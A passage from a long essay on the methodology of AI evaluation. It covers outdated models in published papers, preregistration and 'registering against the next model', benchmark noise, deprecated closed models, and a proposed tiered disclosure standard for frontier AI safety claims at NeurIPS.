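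The index probably understates the difference in such a case. Epoch AI credits each model with its best score across different settings, so a paper that runs a strong model with its tools switched off can have a gap of zero and still show far less than the model can do. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such limits add up by starting from a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and applying nine successive downgrades, ending at about 10%. Six of the steps are estimates and some also involve a change of model, so the final figure is only an illustration.

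Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A weakness found in an old model may persist in its successors, and only a new test can show whether it has. They also found no sign that sceptics choose weaker models, since papers with negative conclusions were no further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. Of 8,921 papers in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, only 8.9% combined every fault by testing a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, using inadequate or undisclosed settings, and drawing a general conclusion about AI without a human comparison.

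Reviewers could catch this kind of misleading result more easily than almost any other, because they can see the abstract and the model's name and don't need the code or the training data. Gringras and Salahshoor offer authors and reviewers a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Under it, authors should report the exact model version, how and when they accessed it for the test, why they chose it rather than a stronger model from the same family, and the details of reasoning mode, tools, scaffold and prompts. They should also report how many times they ran each question and check that their conclusion matches their evidence.

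Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it doesn't state the exact model version, the kind of capability it claims to measure (such as the best available or that of an ordinary product), and the reasoning mode, if there is one. Stating these would take about two sentences. The checklist's separate specification makes the test date a condition, but this list leaves it out, and they acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two versions. Their results favour including the date, because readers need it to work out what the best model was at the time.

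Selective journals may already do better. Ko and colleagues examined 159 studies of medical language models in leading medical journals and found that 50.9% gave a test date, compared with 18.4% in the larger collection. The journals' editors may be stricter, or the journals may attract more careful authors. Still, about half of these studies passed review without a test date.

When a paper tests an older model, it is better for reviewers to ask that it name the model, date the result and limit its conclusion accordingly than to demand a repeat of the test on a newer model. A conclusion limited in this way remains true after the model is no longer available. Repeating the test adds months, during which companies release more models, and a determined referee could delay publication indefinitely by asking for further repeats.

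### What would settle it

The most informative experiment would use papers with known faults. Researchers could take sound AI evaluations and insert, for example, wrong answers in the key, test questions copied from the training data, or an abstract that generalizes about "AI" from one cheap model. They would send the papers to ordinary conference reviewers, paid referees and AI reviewers, and give the same papers, with data and code, to volunteers who normally check results online. They would count the faults each group found, the false alarms it raised and the days it took. NeurIPS has already run a controlled experiment on its own reviewers, with the approval of an ethics board.

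If conference reviewers found most of the faults, regulators would have good reason to ask for peer review before relying on a result. If the volunteers found more faults and found them sooner, open data would deserve priority. AI reviewers would have to do well on papers whose authors had tried to fool them, since their performance on ordinary drafts can't show whether they resist manipulation.

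Published referee reports would allow an easier test. Researchers could compare preprints with the reviewed versions and count how often a headline claim became narrower, a score changed or an error disappeared. The R1 paper is a single case, from a journal that can be selective about its referees. A few hundred comparisons would show whether it is typical.

Settling the dispute about delay requires better test dates. Applying the 180-day assumption to the 746 papers that state their test date would show how much of the difference between 10.45 and 3.52 comes from the assumption and how much from the choice of papers. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028. If some journals, but not others, require papers to state the test date by then, researchers could also compare the two groups before and after the change to see whether fewer abstracts present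 findings about one old model as findings about AI in general.

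## What preregistration can and cannot prevent

Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result. Its supporters want AI evaluators to adopt it, as many psychologists and clinical researchers have. Sceptics question how much a dated plan proves, because an evaluator can run an AI test in minutes, look at the result, and only then write the plan.

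### How picking the best run inflates a score

Suppose an evaluator tries ten configurations of one model, each with its own prompt, temperature and scaffold, on a 500-question benchmark. All ten have a true score of 70%. The standard error of each measured score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. If the ten errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest score will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true one. An evaluator who reports only the best run will publish about 73% on average.

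In practice the errors are correlated, because the same model answers the same questions each time. If the correlation between any two runs is ρ, the expected gain from picking the best run is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves the gain to about 1.6 points.

Rankings often depend on differences this small. Suppose a rival model also has a true score of 70% and the evaluator runs it only once. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten runs will beat it about ten times out of eleven. A company gains the same kind of advantage when it tests several versions privately and submits only the best to a leaderboard. A confidence interval calculated from the winning run does not correct for this, because the formula does not include the nine discarded runs.

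A preregistered plan can remove the bias that comes from testing ten configurations and reporting only the best score. The evaluator can name one configuration in advance, promise to report the average of all ten, or choose the best on one set of questions and report its score on another. Readers who have the plan can then see whether a promised run is missing. But preregistration does not improve the test itself, so the score will still be misleading if the answer key is wrong or the model has already seen the questions.

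### What registration changed in psychology

Preregistration works best as a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and accepts or rejects the paper before the researchers collect any data. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. If the researchers follow the agreed methods, the journal must publish the paper whatever the results. The researchers can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval.

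In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. They think less publication bias and fewer false positives could plausibly explain the gap, though researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier ideas.

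An older example from parapsychology is easier to interpret. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 papers on extrasensory perception and psychokinesis, found that 28.4% of the statistical tests in ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4% in registered reports (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%). If these powers don't exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance at the usual threshold. Only the registered reports are compatible with that figure.

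Preregistration without a journal's promise to publish has a much weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The proportion of positive results was 0.69 in the preregistered studies and 0.68 in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference was not significant. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 against 116, and more than twice as many included an advance calculation of the sample size needed.

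Results in sports science are similar. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, examined 2,006 articles published in 2024, of which 10% were preregistered. Results fully supported the hypothesis in 45% of preregistered studies and 56% of the others, a difference they call negligible in size. However, 28% of hypotheses failed outright in the preregistered group, compared with 15% in the other group.

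None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to register, so more careful researchers may register more often. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the benefit of registered reports comes from the guarantee of publication. Machine learning researchers tried this approach at NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021, which accepted papers before the experiments began. For company evaluations, the nearest equivalent is a contract that lets an outsider publish whatever it finds. Registering a plan is a weaker safeguard if the company can still withhold the result.

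### Cheap runs and a model that already exists

Preregistration protects a drug trial partly because the patients' outcomes don't exist yet when the plan is registered, and nobody can treat 500 people in secret beforehand. An AI evaluator can privately run an evaluation in about an hour, see the results, and then register it as if it had not started, and a reader of the registration would have no way of knowing.

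In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Vaccaro (2026) explains why preregistration matters particularly for behavioural experiments on AI agents. These experiments leave researchers many choices and are cheap to repeat. Experiments on people also leave many choices, but each extra attempt is expensive. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring leave fewer choices.

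To illustrate the problem, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She used every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, which produced 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect, and could even have picked three models that agreed.

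Some of this spread reflects real differences between models and questions, so the analyst's freedom to choose among them doesn't explain all of it. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models really anchor. But the exercise does show that "consistent across three models" means little unless readers know how many models the researcher tried.

In 2023, the economist John Horton and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from low costs. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro answers that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because expense no longer constrains researchers. She is right, but Horton and colleagues have identified a weakness in preregistration. A researcher can test an existing model before writing the plan, so the plan's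 date proves only that the researcher wrote it before publishing the paper.

Preregistration still works when people take part. In a randomised trial that gives some participants an AI assistant and others none, the model may be years old, but nobody knows how the participants will perform. Recruiting them also takes time and money, so it is expensive to run the trial secretly before registering it. The case for making preregistration routine is therefore stronger for these trials than for tests that involve only a model. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift, the improvement in what people can do with AI's help.

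### Registering against the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to restore the missing safeguard against p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it together with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model that a company releases. They can't have tried the procedure on that model beforehand, because it did not exist when they made the plan.

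Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In the first, a model judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews. All the reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so the researchers took the correct share of AI reviews to be zero. In the second, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person ate fewer calories. No one had tried to change these people's diets, so the second day should have been lower about half the time.

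They then acted as a researcher who wants a finding, using 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations used slanted prompts, including one that hinted that polished or generic wording was a sign of AI and another that described the second day as a follow-up on which people might have switched to healthier food. Other configurations changed only the temperature, or gave the model ten items at once. A configuration counted as producing a false effect if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or at least 53% of the second days as lower in calories.

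Choices that look harmless could change the results a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11% to 13% of the reviews as AI when it read them in batches of ten, but none when it read them one at a time, whichever prompt it received.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False effects found | 23 | 44 |
| Absent when the next model ran the same configuration | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
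| Registered test: false effects on the last model before the plan | 1 | 6 |
| Registered test: absent on the first model after it | 1 | 5 |

The first three rows pool models from before and after the registration on 25 March 2026. The last two rows are the registered test. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on GPT-5.4, and six of them did not on Grok 4.20, which came out six days after the registration. Using GPT-5.4 was a small departure from the plan, because it was not on the registered list of pilot models. Thomas and colleagues disclose that they added it for completeness.

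The protocol still blocks at least 60% of false effects when researchers plan ahead by registering the configuration with the highest false rate on the current model, or the one that has most often produced a false effect on the models released so far. If all the models come from one company, it blocks at least 50%, although some of these groups are very small. In diary-task datasets built to contain a real effect, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the same model did.

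### What the two tasks leave open

The diary result is less impressive than it looks because the threshold for a false effect was so low. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 points, so tossing a coin for each pair would reach the 53% threshold almost a third of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%, and only two of the 44 false effects reached that level. They chose the lower threshold to make small shifts visible in a small sample.

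Their published results allow a further check. Of the 184 combinations of model and configuration that gave usable answers in the diary task, 44 (24%) passed the threshold. A configuration that had passed on one model passed on the next 27% of the time. An earlier success was therefore almost no help in predicting the next result, as we would expect if most of the successes were luck. Running the same model on new diaries would probably have identified the lucky successes just as well.

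In the review task, 12% of all usable combinations produced a false effect, but the rate was 26% among those that had already produced one on the previous model. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some configurations produce false effects on successive models. The protocol gives little protection against a prompt that biases every model in the same direction.

Benchmarking also differs greatly from these tasks. Thomas and colleagues used the model to measure reviews and diaries, and it didn't much matter which good model they used. A benchmark measures the model itself, so a company that wants to report how well its new model writes code can't register a plan and then test a competitor's next release instead. A benchmark score also has no known true value, such as zero or 50%, that researchers could use to spot a false result.

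Preregistration may still help when evaluators commit to a method before the model or the test problems are available. An independent evaluator could register its prompts, scaffold and scoring rule before a company releases a model, then run them on release day. A company could register its settings before a mathematics olympiad takes place and report the score on the new problems. In both cases, readers would not have to trust that the evaluator had not seen results before registering. But we can't tell from the two tasks how much either arrangement would reduce the inflation of benchmark scores.

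### What the templates ask for

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) is the earliest of the recent templates for machine learning and predates most of today's work with language models. It is meant for researchers who train a model to predict an outcome. The paper describes an earlier study of how widely posts spread on social media. The researchers could report an accuracy close to 100% when predicting whether a post would get at least ten reposts, mostly because very few posts do. When they predicted the number of reposts instead, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result and present it as a success.

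The preregistration form has two parts. Before training, researchers state the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. Before the final test, they describe the finished model, list any changes to the first part, and say whether they have already used the test data.

Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six doctoral students, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. Several had trouble committing to specific choices. When interviewed afterwards about what they would do if the test score disappointed them, half described steps that involved going back to the test data, which would have made the new score unreliable unless they reported the reuse. Five of the six saw benefits in the form. The study shows that the temptation to reuse test data is common even among trained people who have just filled in a plan, but it can't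 show whether the form reduces that temptation because it had no comparison group.

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for AI evaluations in general, from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) to choosing between two face recognition systems. The protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase, before they run pilots, and finish by explaining every departure from it. They may revise the analysis after a first look at the data if they document the change.

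Vaccaro allows pilots before registration but asks researchers to disclose them, including how many prompts and models they tried. Her template requires the exact model version, the full prompts, the number of retries, and a rule for handling refusals. If another AI model scores the answers, the plan must specify that model and its prompt. Researchers who intend to check a result on several models must list them beforehand and report the results for all of them.

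| Template | Meant for | Deadline for the plan | Distinctive requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofman and colleagues | Models trained to predict an outcome | Before training, then again before the final test | A statement on earlier use of the test data |
| Carro and colleagues | AI evaluations in general | Before pilots | A final report that explains all deviations |
| Vaccaro | Behavioural experiments on AI agents | After pilots, before the main experiment | A history of the pilots |
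| Thomas and colleagues | Studies in which a model labels or judges data | Before the release of the model that counts | A rule that determines which new model qualifies |

Only the last of these can show that the researcher could not have tried the evaluation beforehand on the model being tested. The others depend on the researcher's honesty, although a false statement about pilots is more serious than silence about them. For most evaluations of an existing model, Vaccaro's history of pilots is probably the most useful, because readers can use it to judge roughly how much selection to allow for.

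### Exploration, danger and speed

Preregistration allows unplanned experiments, and it should, because many important findings about AI models came from people trying things out. Vaccaro asks only that researchers label exploratory work as such and confirm surprising findings in a separate registered study. When a plan is bad, it is better to depart from it openly than to follow it.

The search for dangerous behaviour is mostly exploration. A red team that finds a way to make a model help with a weapon should report it at once, whether or not the successful prompt was in a plan. Preregistration becomes useful when the team says how often the behaviour occurs. The prompts that revealed it are a biased sample, so a fresh set chosen under a registered rule would give a fairer estimate. Preregistration is also useful when a company says that it searched and found nothing. The company could register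 in advance how many people will search, for how long, with which tools, and what will count as a finding.

A rigid plan can do harm in tests for dangerous abilities. If evaluators commit to one prompt and it elicits the ability poorly, they may report that a dangerous model is safe. Hofman and colleagues observe that researchers learn with experience when to specify a process rather than its outcome. Evaluators could register how much effort they will put into improving prompts and tools, and their rule for stopping, without committing to a particular prompt.

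Publishing the plan might also reveal the test to the people who train the model. Registries already let researchers get a dated record and keep it private until they have finished. But somebody could then privately register twenty plans and later reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that the registry AsPredicted blocks nearly identical plans, and that the Open Science Framework makes every plan public after a set period.

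Delay is a weaker objection to preregistration than to peer review. Between August 2025 and May 2026, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model on Thomas and colleagues' list. Companies can write their plans while a model is still in training. The main burden is having to make decisions early, which takes the least work for routine benchmarks because evaluators reuse the same procedure each time.

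Supporters of open code reply instead that anyone who doubts a result can rerun it. Vaccaro agrees that critics can rerun the published version, but says this won't show them the versions the researcher abandoned. Critics could try other prompts themselves, and on a popular benchmark they often do. For an experiment that one team designed for one paper, they seldom have the time, and they would be rediscovering what the original team already knew.

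### Plans that nobody compares with the paper

The most damaging objection to preregistration is that researchers often depart from what they registered, even in fields that have registered studies for years. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles that had checked 6,314 studies, almost all of them clinical. On average, between 29% and 37% of the studies had changed at least one primary outcome, the main result a trial sets out to measure. Many of the articles didn't record whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so we can't tell how many changes were hidden.

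*Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 early preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* and found deviations from the registered plans in 25. Only one study disclosed all of its deviations. In sports science, Bennett and colleagues looked at 134 preregistered papers that stated a hypothesis, and in 93 of them the registration had a different hypothesis or none.

Deviating from a preregistered plan is not necessarily a fault. Bennett and colleagues changed their own plan several times. They enlarged the sample because fewer studies than expected were preregistered, merged two groups of journals, and checked all their data instead of a tenth of it. They disclosed each change and also published the originally planned analysis of the journals. Readers can judge such changes only if the paper discloses them.

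Making the plan available isn't enough. In one trial, medical journals sent peer reviewers information about a study's registration, and this did not reduce discrepancies between the registration and the paper. In another project, researchers checked the trials published in five journals over six weeks and sent the editors 58 letters about changed outcomes. A small study at one journal has tried a more promising approach, which is to give one person the specific job of comparing the plan with the paper. An AI reviewer could do a first comparison cheaply if the plan is precise enough. A plan to "test several leading models" is too vague, because almost any paper would satisfy it.

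### What would settle it

An experiment could test directly whether preregistration reduces inflation in benchmark scores. Organisers would give many teams the same model and the same public benchmark, and reward high scores. They would randomly assign some teams to register their configuration in advance, some to choose it freely and report their best score, and some to choose it on one set of questions and report the score on another. They would then run every reported configuration on a large set of new questions. The gap between the reported score and the new one would measure the inflation.

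If registration reduced the gap more than separate question sets did, evaluators should adopt it even for routine benchmarks. If separate sets worked as well, registration would add little to routine benchmarks, and evaluators could reserve it for behavioural experiments, trials with people, and claims to have found nothing. The organisers should also count how many registered teams rehearsed on the benchmark first, which they could do by requiring all teams to use a logged connection to the model.

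Registering against the next model needs a larger test, with a few thousand items per task so that luck alone rarely produces a false effect. Researchers should compare three checks on each false effect: the same model with new items, the next model with the old items, and the next model with new items. If new items alone removed most of the false effects, researchers would not need to wait for a release, but the wait would be justified if the next model removed many more.

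## Whether results can be reproduced when the model is closed

People who want AI evaluation to follow the standards of established sciences argue that a result should be reproducible before anyone relies on it. Critics reply that nobody can meet this standard for most frontier models, because outsiders can use them only through a company's servers. Machine learning adopted its reproducibility rules when researchers could usually run both the code and the model themselves, which made the rules easier to follow.

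### What the rules achieved in open research

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes three measures that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The conference expected, but did not require, code for accepted papers with new algorithms. It required authors to complete a checklist on matters such as error bars and how they had run their experiments. It also invited volunteers, many of them students, to reproduce accepted papers in a public challenge.

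The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, and 84 of their reports went through review. Reviewers noted that authors had supplied code in 5,298 cases, but looked at it in only 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315. Pineau and colleagues said they had no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the papers.

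Later evidence suggests that much of the increase would have happened anyway. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. At NeurIPS, this share rose by 5.04 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.91 points a year afterwards. Across all five conferences and seven kinds of documentation, Coakley and colleagues found no sign that checklists had accelerated the improvement. The main exception was the description of hardware, which became much more common at NeurIPS.

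Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. This estimate is much less reliable than the one for code. It relies on an earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, and five of 15 that shared only data. The AI model checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to code, so a paper would pass even if its code did little more than send questions to a closed model that no longer exists.

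NeurIPS has expanded its challenge to cover AI tools that replicate papers automatically and the reproducibility of AI agents. For its 2026 track on evaluations, it required authors to submit any data and code in final form with the paper, so reviewers no longer had to wait for them.

### Leaked test data

Open code has exposed errors that readers could not have seen from the papers alone. Many of these errors involve data leakage, in which a model's score is too high because it gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. Contamination of a language model's training data is a similar problem. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields and found that leakage had affected 294 papers. Their sample was not representative, so the figure is a minimum and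 cannot be used to estimate the overall error rate.

Their own case study was about predicting civil wars. They examined 12 papers with complete code and data and found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex machine learning models did better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Researchers in this field often fill gaps in their data with estimates. If they do this before separating training data from test data, the estimates can carry information about the test cases into training.

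One of the four papers had wrongly reused a dataset in which someone had already filled in the missing values. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen case of war as riskier than a randomly chosen case of peace. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the error, the complex models' advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

Princeton University's running list of papers affected by leakage, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The Princeton researchers also proposed a form with 21 questions about possible leakage, and later a broader checklist, REFORMS. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentioned a *Nature* paper on cancer that had gathered over 600 citations before anyone found the leakage. Outsiders can't check a closed language model for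 leakage in this way, because they have neither its training data nor the code that prepared it.

### What breaks on a company's server

The plainest problem is that companies withdraw models. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018, of which 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those 20,575 relied on at least one version the company had deprecated, meaning it had announced the version's retirement, and 34.3% on at least one it had already shut down.

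Most papers test several models, so losing access to one doesn't necessarily make the main result impossible to reproduce. For 1,348 papers, about 7% of the group, every closed model they tested from the three companies was no longer available. Dong and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds, since many authors wrote only "ChatGPT". Only 14% of mentions gave an exact version.

A benchmark study can become impossible to rerun within months. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen hosted models in its experiments became unavailable in two waves, in June and July 2026, so nobody can now run the study as specified.

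A company may also change a model without renaming it. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed several GPT models for 18 months on a materials science task. One model's typical error shifted by nearly half a unit within a day, and the researchers could only later trace the shift to a change OpenAI had made on 20 November 2024. Anyone who ran half of an experiment before that day and half after it would have been comparing two different systems.

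Even when the model stays the same, users can't see some of its settings. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) notes that companies add hidden instructions and safety filters. According to Dong and colleagues, results can also depend on where researchers access the model, because a cloud provider or reseller may use different default settings or even supply a different model. Filters are a particular obstacle for safety research. If a company tests a model's knowledge of biology with the filters off, an outsider who repeats the test on the public version may mostly measure the effect of the filters.

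Keeping test sets private and letting others reproduce results are both good practices, but they conflict. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that an impartial third party hold secret test data, but then nobody else can rerun the test. The best compromise is probably for the third party to run it for anyone who asks, on equal terms.

The cost of rerunning a test rises in proportion to the number of runs. Dong and colleagues want authors to report what they spent, but warn reviewers not to penalise teams that can't afford the newest model. They also ask authors to record how they accessed the model, its retirement date and what they plan to do after it is retired, such as publishing the raw outputs or naming an open model as a substitute.

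Saved outputs seem the most useful of these remedies. They let an outsider rescore the answers, look for errors in the answer key and recalculate the confidence interval long after the model has been withdrawn. The outsider still can't find out whether the model would give the same answers again, or how it would have handled a different prompt. Researchers can test both on an open model, but that is a poor substitute when the claim is about what a particular closed model can do.

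### How much a score moves when the model stays the same

A score can be hard to reproduce even when the model is open. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small open models on mathematics problems, varying one condition at a time. One of these conditions was the random seed, a number that determines the chance choices a model makes while writing its answer.

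| What they changed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Up to 15 points |
| Temperature | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which limits how unlikely a chosen word may be | Up to 8 points |
| Computing cluster | Up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another |
| Evaluation software | None for one model, 4.5 points for another |
| Prompt format | Lower scores for instruction-trained models without their usual template |

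The effects of the cluster and the software are more worrying than those of the seed, because they appeared even after averaging over several seeds. Scores varied most on small tests. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the scores of DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B model had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points between runs.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then rechecked published improvements using the same software, one type of rented machine and at least ten seeds for the small tests. Several teams had trained R1-Distill-1.5B further with reinforcement learning. One had reported gains of 10–15% for its Open-RS models, but the new runs showed no significant gain.

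| Model | AIME 2024, average and standard deviation | AIME 2025, average and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

DeepScaleR was the only one of these variants with robust improvements across the benchmarks. Yet the figures imply that, with one run of each model on the 2024 exam, DeepScaleR would score below the starting model about 15% of the time, assuming that the scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. Differences between the improved models are smaller still, so a ranking from single runs would change often. Models trained on worked solutions from stronger models, however, improved consistently in the recheck, including on the newer exam.

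These models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's frontier models, so the size of the swings may not carry over. But separating the causes still requires control of the seed, the software and the machine, which Hochlehnert and colleagues had. With a closed model, the company controls the software and the machine, and often the seed, so an outsider who gets a different score can't tell whether the original was wrong, the model has changed or the hardware is different. The outsider can still repeat the test many times and report the spread, which is enough to show whether a claimed lead is larger than the noise.

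### Disclosure in tiers

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the field's most consequential claims are its least reproducible. They call this an "evidential inversion". Anyone can rerun a test on ImageNet, where little depends on the answer, but when a company concludes that its model is safe enough to release, outsiders often get a summary without the prompts, the scoring rules or the reason for the threshold.

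The pattern is plausible, but the researchers did not measure it. They rated five kinds of claim themselves, partly using published transparency scores. They also compared academic papers with company reports, which never had the same rules. There is a good reason for some of the secrecy, since the questions in a test of weapons knowledge may themselves be dangerous.

Their proposal allows for this. Authors would submit a claim inventory that lists every safety claim in the paper, the material needed to check it, the level of disclosure they want and the remaining uncertainty. For each claim, they would write a scope statement giving the version of the model they tested and the environment, tools and safeguards they used, and then place the claim in one of three tiers.

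| Tier | When it applies | Who sees the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, public | Publication adds no serious risk | Everyone | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| 2, controlled | Publication would be risky, but confidential review is possible | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| 3, restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | Nobody outside | Context only, never a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

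The most important part of the proposal is its rule for the third tier, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call "right-scaling". Authors may keep their evidence secret, but they must limit their claims to what readers can accept without it.

Suppose a company submits a paper claiming that a model called Heron gives untrained people no meaningful help in making a dangerous virus and is therefore safe to release. Virologists wrote 600 questions to test the claim. An AI judge marked 2% of Heron's answers as useful to an attacker, which is below the 5% danger threshold the company had set.

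Tier 1 would require the company to publish the questions, which could show an attacker which steps are difficult. It could publish a harmless set of microbiology questions instead, but the result would support a claim only about microbiology. In tier 2, a panel would read the real questions, the answers, the judge's instructions and the argument for 5%. If Heron had no web search or laboratory software during the test, the panel might accept the claim only for conversations without tools. In tier 3, the company could mention that it had run the test but would have to delete "safe to release". If that claim was the paper's main finding, NeurIPS would not accept it as an empirical safety paper.

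The tier 2 panel would carry out confidential peer review, with better access than ordinary reviewers get, rather than full reproduction. Vishwarupe and colleagues budget 40 to 60 hours per paper for a panel of five to seven people, or around eight hours each. That is enough time to read the evidence closely and perhaps rescore a sample, but hardly enough to rerun a difficult biological evaluation.

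### Can a conference bind a company?

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections to their plan. One is that dangerous material must stay secret. They reply that medical ethics boards and experts on software flaws already examine sensitive material in confidence. They concede that companies or their friends could capture a panel, or that someone could leak the material, and propose fixed terms, logs of who opened what, and a ban on judging recent collaborators. Another objection is that models behave differently in real use than in tests. They answer that reproducibility can't remove this uncertainty, but a scope statement at least lets readers see where it comes from.

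The remaining two objections are that companies don't need NeurIPS and that stricter rules could drive them to publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that companies send their important technical work to the conference because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company report lacks. They add that if a company can't show its evidence even to a confidential panel, readers learn something about the claim from that.

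This is a good defence of the rule for papers that companies choose to submit, but it doesn't help with claims they publish on their own websites on release day. The history of code sharing supports both points. Coakley and colleagues found that since 2018, papers with industry authors have documented their work at least as well as purely academic ones. Over roughly the same period, industry's share of papers fell from its 2018–2021 peak. The researchers suggest that what companies still submit may be essentially academic research, whose code no longer gives them a competitive advantage. A conference can therefore raise the standard of the papers it receives without receiving the most valuable results.

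The plan would also start small. In the first year, NeurIPS would add five questions to its checklist, and in the second a panel would review at most five papers. Labels and penalties would begin in the third year, including outright rejection for authors who claimed tier 2 in bad faith. Earlier checklists had little measurable effect on disclosure, so the first year may change little by itself. Right-scaling has a better chance, because authors who withhold the evidence have to give up their conclusion.

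NeurIPS can't impose rules on a company that doesn't submit papers, but it could write a standard that others enforce. A regulator could refuse to count a tier 3 claim as evidence of safety, or a large customer could require tier 2 review in its contract. Inspectors with inside access could use the same inventory, and unlike the conference panel, they would have time to rerun a test.

### What would settle it

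Companies could settle much of the dispute by restoring a few retired models for independent researchers. The researchers would rerun perhaps 100 published results on the original model versions, using the original code and enough repetitions to measure how much scores vary between runs. They would then repeat the tests on the models the companies now offer under the same names. If only the original versions reproduced the published scores, the remedy would be to keep retired versions available for research. If the original versions also failed to reproduce them, hidden settings or poor documentation would be a likelier cause, and keeping old versions available would not help on its own.

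NeurIPS could pilot the three tiers by sending the same safety papers to ordinary reviewers and to a confidential panel, then counting how many claims each group narrowed. If the panel found faults that the ordinary reviewers had missed, giving it access would be worth the trouble. The organisers should also track whether companies submit fewer safety papers once the rule applies, because that would show how much they value the conference's approval.

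### Errors that survive a rerun

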